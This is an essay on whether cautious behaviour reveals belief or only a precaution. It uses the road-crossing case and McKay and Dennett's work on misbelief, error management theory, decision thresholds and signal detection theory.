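# Can behaviour show that an agent believes something, or only that it is being careful?

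## The road-crossing case and the terms it needs

To attribute a belief to someone is to say that she takes something to be true. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so people infer it from behaviour. A man who packs an umbrella presumably expects rain, and a bird that flies up at a rustle in the grass presumably takes the rustle for a predator. Psychologists and students of animal behaviour rely on this kind of inference in their experiments, philosophers of mind argue about what could justify it, and researchers now apply it to language models. The inference is less reliable when the behaviour may be a precaution. The man may think rain quite unlikely and carry the umbrella because he is wearing his only good suit, in which case the umbrella is better evidence that he wants to protect the suit than that he expects rain.

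In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett ask whether natural selection could ever favour false beliefs. Some of the likeliest candidates are cases in which one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. An omnivore that wrongly avoids a wholesome food loses a meal, while one that wrongly eats a poisonous food may die, so an animal that too readily judges food poisonous might outlive an accurate one. McKay and Dennett object that the animal need not believe the food is poisonous, since it might have no opinion and still stay away. As an everyday example, they note that people look before crossing a road even when they are "almost positive" that nothing is coming.

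### What the glance could mean

The crudest reading of the pedestrian's behaviour, that she believes a car is coming, fits it badly. She looks to find out whether one is coming, and if she already believed one was, she would have more reason to stay on the kerb than to check. She would also be wrong every time the road turned out to be empty.

McKay and Dennett attribute a weaker belief to her, that there *might* be an oncoming vehicle. An empty road does not make that belief false, because as far as she could tell before she looked, a vehicle might have been there.

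We can also describe her without any yes-or-no belief. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and hers in an oncoming car may be 0.01. A credence is neither true nor false on a single occasion, but it can fit the evidence well or badly. If a car turns up on one crossing in a hundred, 0.01 is the right figure for every crossing, including the one when a car comes. Credences also explain why she looks for cars but does not look up for a tile that might fall from the roof behind her. The two dangers differ in how likely they are and how much effort it takes to guard against them, and a bare belief that something might happen includes neither. In a note, McKay and Dennett set aside the difference between probabilistic and all-or-nothing conceptions of belief because, they say, their problem arises for both. Where the difference matters, philosophers call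 the all-or-nothing kind "outright belief".

Finally, she may have no view. Agnosticism, or suspending judgement, means believing neither a claim nor its negation. A pedestrian at a blind corner may be agnostic about traffic and follow a rule of always looking. Another may look because her parents drilled her to, without thinking about traffic. The pedestrian who is almost positive is less clearly agnostic. If being nearly sure is enough for outright belief, she believes that the road is empty and looks anyway.

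A person may also react in a way that conflicts with what she believes. McKay and Dennett borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic, associative state that triggers behaviour directly. Their example is a visitor who trembles on the glass-floored Skywalk over the Grand Canyon although she does not believe she is in danger. A pedestrian who was once hit by a car might flinch at every kerb in the same way. McKay and Dennett deny that aliefs are beliefs, however much they look like beliefs from outside.

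### Two errors, and an ambiguity in both

The pedestrian makes a false positive error if she treats an absent danger as present, here by stopping to check an empty road. She makes a false negative error if she treats a present danger as absent, here by stepping out in front of a car. The first error delays her by a second or two, while the second may kill her. Writers on the subject call this difference asymmetric error costs. Under error symmetry, both errors would be equally bad, as they would be if she had to stake her life on whether a car was coming.

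The word "treating" can refer to thinking or doing, and not every author keeps the two apart. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, examine a 2006 paper by the psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle. That paper defines a false positive once for beliefs (adopting a belief that is not true) and once for actions (doing something that does not bring the expected benefit). A page later, Haselton and Nettle explain that by adopting a belief they mean behaving or reasoning as if the claim were true. McKay and Efferson object that this again conflates belief with action. The road-crossing case supports their objection, because someone who checks an empty road has taken a precaution that turned out to be needless but, on every reading except the crudest, has not believed anything false.

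### A working definition of belief

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, so McKay and Dennett looked for a definition that would commit them to as little as possible. They define a belief as a functional state of an organism that embodies its "endorsement of a particular state of affairs as actual". A state is functional if it is defined by what causes it and what it causes, regardless of what it is made of. The definition suits both philosophers who think of beliefs as representations in the head and those who think of them as dispositions to act and react in certain ways. A misbelief is a belief, in this sense, that is false.

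Much depends on the word "actual" in the definition. A pedestrian who looks out of caution does not endorse as actual that a car is coming. If McKay and Dennett are right about her, she endorses that a car is possible given what she has seen so far. The definition is harder to apply if she has a credence of 0.01 that a car is coming, because she then endorses neither that a car is coming nor that the road is empty. It is also unclear how the definition applies to a rule that she follows without thinking.

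Commentators noticed such gaps. Replying in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett call the definition "deliberately oversimplified" and concede that it blurs the boundaries between several arguably distinct states. They also admit to leaving out acceptance, an omission the philosopher Keith Frankish had objected to. To accept a claim is to treat it as true for the purposes of some decision, whether or not one believes it. McKay and Dennett add that many people keep the word "belief" for weighty matters such as religion and politics, and would never use it for something as everyday as whether there is beer in the fridge. The pedestrian's belief about traffic, if she has one, is of this everyday kind.

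### Three things that "bias" can mean

Three people cross a road at a spot where a car comes along on one crossing in a hundred, and all three stop and look every time. Ruth puts the chance of a car at one in five, although she has crossed there for years and could have learned the true rate. Omar mistakes the wind in the trees for an engine, and his estimate of the danger fits what he seems to hear. Ines hears accurately and puts the chance at one in a hundred, but she looks because it takes almost no effort. An observer could call all three biased towards caution, but Ruth has a distorted credence, Omar has distorted perception of the evidence, and Ines has a low threshold for acting.

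The word "bias" has long been ambiguous. Vaughan's 1936 psychology textbook, quoted by Hahn and Harris (2014), describes a bias as both "a point of view" and "a preparedness for acting, thinking, or judging". McKay and Efferson try to separate the two senses. On their account, behaviour shows an interesting bias when, over many occasions, the agent makes some types of error more often than others. Ruth, Omar and Ines all meet that description, since they make many needless checks and never step out in front of a car. For an interesting *cognitive* bias, the agent's beliefs must also depart systematically from those of a Bayesian, an ideal reasoner who revises probabilities correctly in the light of all the available evidence. Ruth's beliefs depart in this way, but Ines's do not. Omar is harder to classify, because his case depends on whether the engine he seems to hear counts as part of his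 evidence. McKay and Efferson add the word "interesting" to exclude a trivial sense of bias, in which anyone who thinks one outcome more likely than another is biased, including everyone who doubts that the world will end in the next five minutes.

They also give an example in which belief plays no part. A winnower is a farm machine that blows light chaff away from heavier grain. It can err by losing wheat or keeping chaff, and a farmer who minds losing wheat more will turn the blower down. The machine then makes more mistakes than it would at a higher speed, but they matter less to the farmer. Its output is markedly biased, but nobody would explain this by saying that the winnower overestimates the amount of wheat.

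McKay and Efferson give reason to doubt that an observer could tell Ruth from Ines by watching them at the kerb. In one of their models, an agent's caution depends on three quantities: how likely she thinks the dangerous state is, how much worse she thinks the more serious error would be, and how confident she is that the errors differ in seriousness at all in this situation. Raising any of them makes her more cautious, and a fall in one can be offset by a rise in the others. Infinitely many combinations therefore lead to the same increase in caution, and McKay and Efferson conclude that behaviour of this kind leaves the underlying beliefs "radically underdetermined". Their conclusion applies to an observer who knows only the agent's tendency to take the precaution. It does not rule out an experiment that holds two of the quantities fixed and varies the third.

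Telling Omar from Ines raises a similar problem, for which psychologists have a standard tool, signal detection theory. It uses the rate at which an observer reports a signal that is present (hits) and the rate at which she reports one that is absent (false alarms). Researchers convert both rates into units of standard deviation. They then use the difference between them to calculate d′, which measures how well she tells signal from noise, and use their sum to calculate c, which measures her leaning towards one answer. Many researchers have taken a change in c to mean that the observer has changed her policy for answering while her perception stayed the same.

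In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues show that this does not follow. They simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. Ten simulated observers each judged 1,000 lines. The lines measured 5 or 7 centimetres, and an observer called a line long if it looked longer than 6. The tails changed apparent length by 13 per cent in one direction or the other, while the 6-centimetre cut-off stayed fixed. The bias was therefore perceptual by construction, yet it changed c and left d′ unchanged. Moving the cut-off without changing perception could have produced exactly the same hits and false alarms. The simulation cannot show how often real biases are perceptual, but Witt and colleagues think researchers have used other methods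 to make a convincing case that one illusion, in which two beeps make a single flash of light look like two, changes what people see.

### Why it matters which one it is

Ruth is mistaken about the traffic. A count of passing cars should change her mind, and she might then stop looking or, like Ines, keep looking anyway. Omar misheard, though he may have reasoned well from what he heard, and Ines has made no mistake.

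They also behave differently when the stakes change. Suppose each of them, standing safely on the pavement, is offered a bet that wins ten pounds if a car appears and loses one pound if none does. Ruth should accept, since she puts the chance of a car at one in five and so expects to come out ahead, while Ines, who puts it at one in a hundred, should refuse. Omar's answer will depend on the wind. A pedestrian who looks purely from habit may refuse the bet and still turn her head on a street closed to traffic. Predicting what a cautious agent will do in new circumstances therefore requires knowing why it is cautious, which a long record of looking at the old crossing will not show.

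The difference between believing something and being careful also matters when we accuse someone of deception or dishonesty. Suppose Ines says "there's nothing coming" as she turns to check. If her glance shows that she believes a car is coming, she is saying the opposite of what she believes, but if it shows only that she is careful, her remark may be sincere. Some philosophers explain self-deception with a theory on which the evidence people demand before believing something depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in either direction. Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, replies that the theory in all likelihood describes acceptance, not belief, and so probably has little bearing on self-deception. If he is right, someone who acts on thin evidence because the stakes are high need not have deceived herself.

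### Four views

There are four competing views of what caution reveals. The first, which McKay and Dennett raise as an objection, is that an agent can be cautious without believing there is danger, because a low credence in the danger or a cautious action policy ("when in doubt, take the precaution") is enough. The second is error management theory, which Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) set out in a general form in *The evolution of error*. It holds that selection favours biases towards whichever error did less harm in the ancestral past, and some of its defenders think those biases lie in belief itself. Third, interpretationists such as Dennett hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make best sense of its behaviour as a whole, so a wide enough pattern of choices can reveal far more about belief than a single glance at the kerb. Fourth, Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical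 reasoning and acceptance in a context* that people often act on claims they accept for the purpose at hand, and that a person can reasonably accept in one setting what she would not accept in another.

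## The view that cautious behaviour needs no belief in the danger

The example of the omnivore that refuses wholesome food comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who used it in 1990 to argue that the most accurate minds are not always the most likely to survive. In Stich's version, which McKay and Dennett quote, the animal avoids a food because it has come to believe that the food is poisonous. Dennett gave a similar example in 1987, about an animal that fights its rivals. He thought the animal might do better to believe that it could not beat some rivals it could in fact beat, because ranking rivals roughly takes less effort than ranking them exactly, and a margin of safety protects the animal on a bad day.

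In both stories, the animal could get the benefits credited to its false belief without holding that belief. The omnivore is helped or harmed only through what it eats. A second animal that had no opinion about the food but left it alone would miss the same meals as Stich's animal, avoid the same poisons and survive just as well. This is why McKay and Dennett object that the omnivore "might remain quite agnostic". The objection applies equally to Dennett's fighter, which could stay out of doubtful fights without the false belief.

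McKay and Dennett make the same argument about jealousy. Error management theorists predict that people will see more romantic interest between their partners and others than there is, because missing an affair would have harmed their ancestors more than suspecting one needlessly. McKay and Dennett answer that a jealous person need not believe there is an affair and might only be watching closely for signs of one. A man who searches his wife's phone may not have decided whether she is having an affair, and he would have less reason to search if he had.

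Selection could have produced such caution through a cautious action policy, without any false belief. McKay and Dennett write that errors "may not need to be managed doxastically", meaning through belief. Their claim is about what caution requires, so some cautious animals may still believe in the danger. In their reply to commentators, McKay and Dennett say they do not doubt that selection favours a bias towards the less harmful error. They maintain only that such a bias can consist of "judiciously biased action policies" in an agent that revises its beliefs exactly as the evidence requires. Haselton and Buss had pointed out that selection may have used false beliefs even where they were not needed, and McKay and Dennett agree that this is an empirical question.

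An animal that acts cautiously when in doubt must still have some way of registering doubt. An omnivore that avoided every food would starve, so it has to respond differently to a strange mushroom and to the berries it ate yesterday. It might do so because it has a low credence that the mushroom is poisonous, because it believes the mushroom might be poisonous, or merely because it is sensitive to unfamiliar smells. The pedestrian, too, presumably has many beliefs that bear on her caution, such as that roads carry traffic and that cars injure people. The view denies that her caution also requires the belief that a car is coming now.

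Some protective responses involve no belief. People often cough when nothing threatens their lungs, and McKay and Efferson explain this by pointing out that a needless cough does much less harm than disease. They see no need to suppose that the body distorts the information it receives.

Delusions look like an exception, because a deluded person seems to have a belief if anyone does. Some psychologists regard delusional jealousy as the extreme end of ordinary jealousy and explain both by the consequences of error. McKay and Dennett reply that it is disputed whether delusions are beliefs. People with Capgras delusion, who say that an impostor has replaced someone they love, rarely report the loved one missing. This suggests that a person can sincerely assert a danger without believing in it. But that inference depends on treating conduct as a guide to belief, which the omnivore example was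 meant to cast doubt on.

### How small a chance can justify a precaution

The omnivore might be agnostic, but how unsure of a danger can an agent be and still have good reason to guard against it? The answer follows from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the pedestrian's credence that a car is coming, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If she takes the precaution, she makes an error only if the road is empty, so her expected cost from error is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If she does without it, she makes an error only if a car is coming, and her expected cost is *p* × C_FN. The precaution is the better choice when the first product is smaller than the second, which happens when

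*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the credence above which the precaution is worth taking. Each error cost is how much worse things turn out after the error than they would have after the right choice. McKay and Efferson calculate it the same way, adding what the agent loses by the error to what she would otherwise have gained.

Suppose a precaution takes a pedestrian 1 unit of time and trouble, and an accident would do her 10 million units of harm. A false positive then loses her 1 unit and a false negative loses her 10 million minus the unit she saved, so the threshold for taking the precaution is 1 in 10 million. If she crosses ten roads a day, she would need about 2,700 years to make 10 million crossings. If she expected to be run down more than once in that time, she would have reason to take the precaution every day. A credence of 0.01 is 100,000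 times the threshold. It would still be well above the threshold if only one oncoming car in a thousand would hit her, since that would raise the threshold to about 1 in 10,000.

When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. It falls to one quarter when a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, and to one tenth when it is nine times as bad. McKay and Efferson point out that a modest difference between the errors therefore produces most of the fall in the threshold. They also allow for agents who do not always choose the better option. In one case they plot, such an agent needs a credence about 1.7 times as high as the formula gives in order to take the precaution at least nine times in ten. When a false negative is nine times as bad, that means a credence of 0.17 instead of 0.1. She still takes the precaution regularly while thinking that the danger is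 probably absent.

An agent can also be wrong nearly every time she acts even if all her beliefs are accurate. McKay and Efferson imagine the actor George Clooney in a bar, where a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman if he thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will welcome it. Suppose that 2 per cent of women would, and he knows this. He then approaches every woman he meets, and 98 per cent of his approaches are unwelcome. An observer who counted only the rejections might think he was deluded about how attractive he is to women.

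An observer can also use the formula to judge how much a precaution reveals about belief. If the agent follows the formula, whether she takes the precaution shows whether her credence in the danger is above or below the threshold. When the threshold is 1 in 10 million, looking before she crosses shows almost nothing about how likely she thinks traffic is, but not looking would show that she is extraordinarily sure the road is empty, unless she was careless or forgot.

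Precautions that require a large sacrifice are better evidence of belief in a danger. Suppose a woman sells her house for 40 per cent of its value because she fears that the sea will destroy it. Selling costs her 60 per cent of the value, while staying would cost her all of it if the sea came. If she minds losses in proportion to their size, her threshold for selling is a probability of 0.6, so she must think the loss of the house more likely than not. The objection about the omnivore is much weaker here, because an agnostic would probably have stayed. It is strongest where caution requires little sacrifice and the harm would be grave, as with the pedestrian and the omnivore.

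### Staking one's life on an empty road

McKay and Dennett then suppose that the pedestrian must bet on whether a car is coming, and that she will die if she is wrong either way. They think she might well bet that the road is empty, though she would look before crossing it. They cite Bratman for the bet, and his work on acceptance includes similar cases. In one, as Lynch retells it, a man budgets for building work by assuming that every contractor will charge the top of the estimate. If someone offered him a bet on the actual total, he would reason differently.

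Anyone who reads beliefs directly off actions must conclude that the pedestrian believes a car is coming when she looks and believes none is coming when she bets, although she has learned nothing in between. The decision threshold explains both actions without a change of belief. Her credence of 0.01 that a car is coming is far above 1 in 10 million, so she looks, and far below one half, so she bets on an empty road. McKay and Dennett call the life bet a paradigm case of error symmetry. Either error would kill her, so the two are equally bad and her choice depends only on which outcome she thinks more likely. The bet is therefore better evidence than the glance of what she thinks about the traffic.

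A forced bet at even stakes is limited evidence of belief, because it shows only whether a person's credence is above or below one half. Imagine someone who must stake her life on whether the top card of a shuffled pack is a heart. She should bet that it is not, since three cards in four are not hearts, but she has no idea what the card is, and few people would say she believes it is not a heart. Someone who had peeked and seen a spade would bet the same way. Similarly, a pedestrian who is agnostic about the traffic but thinks it slightly more likely that the road is empty would make the same bet as one who is convinced that it is.

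The life bet therefore supports McKay and Dennett's conclusion that the pedestrian lacks a belief better than it would support the conclusion that she has one. If believing that a car is coming requires thinking it more likely than not, a pedestrian who bets that the road is empty does not believe that a car is coming. Her bet does not show that she believes the road is empty, because she had to choose one side. Varying the stakes would narrow down her credence further.

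Even stakes are also uninformative when the agent thinks both outcomes equally likely. McKay and Efferson illustrate this with a 2009 experiment by Wilke and Barrett, in which participants searched for fruit and other resources on a computer. After each hit or miss, they predicted whether the next try would be a hit or a miss, and every correct prediction earned the same amount. The sequence was as random as coin tosses, but participants guessed as if hits came in streaks. Their guesses do not prove that anyone believed in the streaks. With equal rewards, a guess of "hit" seems to show only a credence of at least one half in a hit, and a participant who had realised that the sequence was random would have a credence of exactly one half. That participant would have earned just as much on average by guessing in streaks as in any other way.

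McKay and Efferson suggest telling participants in advance that they will see 50 hits and 50 misses in random order. After two hits, the chance of another is 48 in 98, so the better guess is a miss. Participants who kept guessing "hit" after a hit would lose money, which would be convincing evidence of a mistaken belief.

### Looking in order to find out

An omnivore that avoids a food that may be unsafe protects itself without learning anything about the food. By contrast, a pedestrian who looks before crossing protects herself only by learning whether it is safe to cross, so looking would be useless if she meant to cross whatever she saw.

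She can cross without looking, wait for a minute without looking, or look first and wait only if a car is coming. Suppose that she loses 1 unit of utility by looking, 60 by waiting and 10 million in an accident. If her credence that a car is coming is 0.01, crossing without looking has an expected loss of 100,000, and waiting without looking has a loss of 60. Looking first has an expected loss of only 1.6, because she loses 1 by looking and has a 1% chance of losing another 60 by waiting.

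If she is certain that the road is empty, she will cross whether or not she looks, and if she is certain that a car is coming, she will wait either way. In both cases looking loses her a unit and gains her nothing. With these numbers, looking is the best of the three plans only when her credence that a car is coming is between about 1 in 10 million and 59 in 60. A deliberate look is therefore evidence that she is uncertain, and evidence against the reading that she firmly believes a car is coming. But the range is so wide that the look reveals little about how likely she thinks a car is.

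An observer also has to know what the agent is trying to find out. A pedestrian who hears a lorry may be certain that it is coming and still look, because she wants to know how fast it is going or when it will have passed. Her look is evidence that she is uncertain about its speed or timing, not about whether there is a lorry.

A person can decide to check something without becoming less confident about it. Lynch discusses an example by the philosopher Keith DeRose, in which a couple drive to the bank on a Friday to pay in their salaries and see long queues. The husband suggests coming back the next day, because he found the bank open on a Saturday two weeks ago. His wife reminds him that banks sometimes change their hours, and that a large cheque they have written will bounce if the salaries are not paid in before Monday. DeRose describes the husband as deciding, because of these higher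 stakes, to go in and make sure, while "remaining as confident as I was before" that the bank will be open on Saturday.

Lynch compares this with a case in which one member of a couple leaving on holiday asks the other whether the stove is off. The reminder here mentions both the risk of a fire and the fact that the other person forgot to turn the stove off a few days earlier. The first point makes an error more serious, while the second is evidence that there may have been one. If the driver turns the car round, that alone doesn't show whether he has become less sure that the stove is off, has thought harder about the fire, or both.

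None of this applies to a look made purely out of habit, which is no sign of doubt about the traffic. Compulsive checking can have even less to do with uncertainty. McKay and Dennett note that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally do not believe that their repeated actions are needed to prevent the event they dread. So before treating a look as evidence of uncertainty, an observer has to establish that the person was looking for an answer. One sign would be that she stops looking once she has the answer from another source.

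### The same caution from different beliefs

So far the pedestrian's credence has been fixed, but credences change as evidence comes in. Signal detection theory has a rule for how strong the evidence must be before a precaution is worth taking, and Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, use it to argue that selection favours biased judgement. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of getting that evidence if the danger is present divided by the probability of getting it if the danger is absent. With costs measured as before, the agent should take the precaution when the likelihood ratio exceeds a criterion:

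criterion = (prior odds against the danger) × (C_FP / C_FN).

The prior odds are the odds of danger before the new evidence arrives. The rule follows from the decision threshold, which is that the agent should act when the odds of danger exceed C_FP / C_FN. Evidence multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, so a rarer danger requires stronger evidence to reach the threshold.

Haselton and Nettle apply the rule to an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. They assume nine sticks for every snake, and that the animal loses 1 unit by jumping away from a stick. If it also loses only 1 unit by missing a snake, the criterion is 9, and the animal should stay put unless the evidence for a snake is strong. If it loses 50 units by missing a snake, the criterion falls to 0.18, and the animal should jump even when what it sees is five times as typical of sticks as of snakes.

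Haselton and Nettle say that the animal that jumps adopts the belief that there is a snake. They write that a stick may by then be over five times as likely as a snake given the evidence. The odds against a snake are longer than that, 50 to 1 at the criterion for jumping, because sticks were nine times as common to start with. The animal's credence in a snake is therefore just under 2 per cent. McKay and Dennett define believing something as endorsing it as actual, and by that definition the animal hardly believes that a snake is there. Haselton and Nettle can call its state a belief only because they count behaving as if something were true as believing it.

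The criterion is a product of two factors, so agents with different expectations can have the same criterion. Ada and Ben are gardeners who decide each evening in April whether to cover their seedlings against frost. Before checking the thermometer, Ada thinks there is a 50% chance of frost, and Ben thinks there is a 90% chance. Ada minds losing her seedlings nine times as much as covering them needlessly, while Ben's seedlings are so cheap that he minds both errors equally. The table shows what they do after two different thermometer readings. The first reading is five times as common before mild nights as before frosty ones, and the second is twenty times as common.

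| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in frost before the reading | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cost of lost seedlings relative to needless covering | 9 | 1 |
| Criterion | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Decision threshold | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| After the first reading: credence in frost | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| After the first reading: action | covers | covers |
| After the second reading: credence in frost | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| After the second reading: action | leaves uncovered | leaves uncovered |

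After the first reading, Ben thinks frost is likely and Ada thinks it is unlikely, but both cover their plants. They would also act alike after any other reading, because each compares the reading's likelihood ratio with the same threshold. A neighbour who saw the same thermometer and watched them every night for years would have no reason to think their beliefs differed.

Psychologists often work with the logarithm of the criterion, which turns the product into a sum. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* points out that expectations and payoffs have additive effects on where an ideal observer should set her criterion. Ada's shift towards covering comes entirely from the costs and Ben's from how often he expects frost, but the two shifts are equal. Altered perception could also produce the same shift, as it did in Witt and colleagues' simulation, and *Dynamic Integration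 of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* makes the same point about a model of monkeys' choices when one answer earns a larger reward.

Researchers can manipulate these influences one at a time in a laboratory. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* describes an experiment in which people reported whether a faint target was present. The researchers pushed them towards answering "present" in three ways. For one group, a cue drew attention to one side of the screen, which is known to change how strong a contrast looks. For a second group, the target was present nine times as often as it was absent. A third group was penalised five times as heavily for missing a target as for reporting one that was not there. An ideal observer who had learned the rates and penalties would use a criterion of 1/9 in the second group and 1/5 in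 the third. If the penalty had been nine times as large, the criterion would have been 1/9 in both, as it is for Ada and Ben. The researchers know why each group leans towards "present" because they arranged it, whereas the gardeners' neighbour sees only the covers.

The neighbour could learn more if the costs changed, but only if they became the same for both gardeners. If seedlings became twice as valuable to both, both criteria would halve and the gardeners would go on acting alike. Suppose instead that Ada switches to seedlings as cheap as Ben's, so that she too minds both errors equally. Her criterion rises to 1 while his stays at 1/9, and after the first reading she leaves her plants uncovered and he covers his.

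## The view that evolved caution works through biased beliefs

Unlike Ada and Ben, who could explain why they cover their seedlings, an animal that jumps away from a stick cannot explain its caution. If that caution suits the dangers around the animal, the most likely explanation is natural selection. Error management theory describes how selection could produce such caution. Martie Haselton and the psychologist David Buss named the theory in 2000, and Haselton and Nettle later gave it a mathematical form. It predicts that judgements made under uncertainty will be biased towards the less harmful error, and this bias may increase the total number of errors.

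In this theory, a bias depends on how harmful each kind of error was for our ancestors, so the theory can predict fears that make little sense today. Haselton and Nettle point out that people learn to fear snakes and spiders on less evidence than they need to fear cars, guns or electrical outlets, which are now much more dangerous. In experiments they cite, people overestimated how often electric shocks accompanied pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets. The participants were estimating, not taking precautions, so these results give the theory's defenders some reason to think that the bias can affect belief as well as action.

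### The cases behind the theory

In the snake-and-stick case, if the snake is harmful enough, it is worth jumping at a credence of just under 2 per cent that the shape is a snake. The direction of the bias depends on how much each kind of error harms the animal. With nine sticks for every snake, an animal should ignore a shape that looks equally like either if missing a snake would harm it less than nine times as much as jumping needlessly. Haselton and Nettle describe this as a bias against detecting snakes.

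In their second example, a woman must judge whether a man would stay and help to raise a child. They assume that 40 per cent of men would desert her and that she loses 5 units by turning down a man who would have stayed. If she would lose 30 units by trusting a deserter, she should trust a man only when the odds that he will stay are at least 6 to 1. To reach those odds, she needs evidence that is at least four times as likely to come from a man who would stay as from one who would leave. She should therefore turn down a man who she thinks has an 80 per cent chance of staying, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she thought him unreliable.

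Randolph Nesse, who works on evolutionary medicine, calls the general idea the smoke-detector principle. Burnt toast and a burning house can put similar particles into the air, so an alarm that never reacted to toast would miss some fires. Manufacturers accept the false alarms because a missed fire is much worse. Nesse applies the principle to coughing, allergy and anxiety. Haselton and Nettle report that drugs that dampen these defences usually do patients little harm, as one would expect if many of the responses were false alarms.

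Dennett's example of a beast that underrates itself as a fighter also fits this view, although he described it before the theory had a name. The passage that McKay and Dennett quote gives two reasons for the beast's error, a margin of safety and a saving of effort. The margin of safety doesn't require a false belief, because a beast that knew it would beat a certain rival three times in four could still decline the fight. The saving of effort is a better argument for a false belief, because it could explain why the beast lacks an accurate one.

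### Biased behaviour and biased belief

Nobody in this debate denies that selection biases behaviour towards the less harmful error. McKay and Efferson point out that this already follows from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which an agent weights the value of each outcome by its probability. In their view, error management theory goes further only if it includes the claim that biased behaviour sometimes rests on beliefs that depart systematically from the evidence.

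Two imaginary smoke alarms show how the same behaviour could come from either caution or a biased belief. The first measures smoke accurately and goes off at 2 units. The second shows twice the true amount and goes off when its reading reaches 4. Both therefore sound at 2 units of smoke, and neither saves more lives. They would behave differently only if the reading also controlled something else. For example, if it switched on a fan that was meant to start at 3 units, the second alarm would start the fan at 1.5.

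The same holds for animals. Suppose that missing a snake is nine times as bad as jumping needlessly, so an animal should jump when the chance of a snake is above 10 per cent. One animal estimates the chance accurately and jumps at 10 per cent. Another overestimates the odds ninefold but jumps only when it thinks a snake is more likely than not. Both jump on the same occasions. If the second animal used its inflated estimate to choose where to feed, and also allowed for a bite being worse than a lost meal, it would count the danger twice and give up good feeding grounds.

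McKay and Efferson find a gap of this kind in an argument about courtship. Haselton and Nettle reason that men who assume women are interested in them will miss fewer chances to have children than men with unbiased judgement, and that selection should therefore favour the assumption. A man who thought every woman he met wanted to sleep with him would miss no chances, but he would probably harm himself in other ways by pursuing them all. A man with accurate beliefs could decide how often rejection was worth risking.

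Haselton and Nettle call a judgement unbiased if the agent adopts a belief whenever the evidence is more typical of the belief being true than of it being false. McKay and Efferson object that this standard is correct only if the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with. They imagine an airport guard who searches everyone in a style of clothing about five times as common among terrorists as among other people. Terrorists are so rare that almost everyone he searches is innocent. By Haselton and Nettle's standard, an animal that ignores an ambiguous shape because sticks are so common is biased against believing there is a snake, although it may believe exactly what the evidence supports. Departing from the standard is therefore not evidence of distorted belief.

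### The exchange of 2009

In a commentary published with McKay and Dennett's article, Haselton and Buss agreed entirely that biased action could manage errors without any false belief. But they pointed out that showing selection could have worked this way does not show that it did. Selection could also have cooled the human body by some means other than sweating, such as the panting of dogs, yet people sweat. They wrote that the theory's logic does not specify where the bias enters between perception and action, and that researchers have to settle the matter case by case. They nevertheless thought it unlikely that selection had biased action alone.

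Haselton and Buss suggested three ways a man might benefit from falsely believing that a woman is interested in him. The belief could motivate him to court her, and it could calm his fear of rejection. The confidence it gave him, or the efforts it prompted, could also win over a woman who was not interested at first. If she turned him down, he could revise the belief and lose little.

McKay and Dennett answered that a policy of approaching women would motivate him just as well as a belief would. They saw no obvious difference between the first suggestion and the second, since calming his fear is also a way of getting him to act. They also wondered why selection would produce a fear of rejection and then a false belief to counteract it. The third suggestion seemed more promising to them, because women might find confidence attractive in itself.

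The third suggestion is stronger because it gives the belief an effect that a policy might lack. An animal's belief that there is a snake in the grass doesn't affect whether there is one, but a man's confidence can change how a woman responds to him. He could act confident without the belief, but that would work only if people could not see through the act. McKay and Dennett consider a similar case in which two players each go into a match believing that they will win. At least one of them is wrong, yet the belief may help both if it makes them visibly confident. This benefit could lead selection to favour false beliefs even where the two kinds of error were equally harmful.

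In the original article, McKay and Dennett accepted one kind of false belief as a good candidate for being favoured by selection. These were positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about one's own qualities, control over events and future. Another commentary, by Justin Kruger and colleagues, objected that the evidence for such illusions is mixed. McKay and Dennett also distinguished between a useful false belief and a useful system that produces false beliefs. A system that makes an animal too ready to believe a snake is present might survive because it rarely misses a real one, while its false alarms would be by-products that did no good themselves.

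Dominic Johnson, who studies politics and evolution, wrote another commentary on McKay and Dennett's article, about the belief that gods or spirits punish wrongdoing. He argued that selfishness became more dangerous once people had language and could reason about one another's minds, because news of a selfish act could spread to those who had not seen it. Someone who believed that supernatural agents were watching would overestimate the risk of detection and behave better. She would sometimes pass up a selfish act that nobody would have discovered, but missing the benefit would harm her less than being caught.

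Johnson admitted that an atheist could simply become more prudent. He replied that fear of supernatural watchers might have been easier for selection to produce than a cautious policy, or a smaller step from the fear of human watchers that people already had. He also thought the whole point of error management theory was that overestimating the danger is more advantageous than judging it correctly, but here he assumed what McKay and Dennett dispute. Finally, he cited evidence that religious beliefs help groups to survive better than similar secular beliefs do, but this evidence compares two kinds of belief rather than a belief and a policy.

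McKay and Dennett had already noted that selection could have directly raised people's estimates of their chances of being detected, without involving gods, or left those estimates accurate and made people act more prudently. They allowed that these simpler solutions might not have been available, and that selection could have used supernatural beliefs that already existed for other reasons. But they found a lack of evidence that belief was responsible for the good behaviour.

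McKay and Dennett discuss an experiment by Jesse Bering and colleagues in which students who heard that a ghost had recently appeared in the testing room were less willing to cheat on a computer task. The researchers did not record which students believed in ghosts. McKay and Dennett suggest that the story may have worked through alief. A student with no opinion about ghosts might also have decided not to take the chance. In another experiment, by Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan, people gave more money away in an anonymous game after unscrambling sentences containing words such as "God". Words such as "civic" and "contract" had a comparable effect, although they do not refer to a supernatural watcher.

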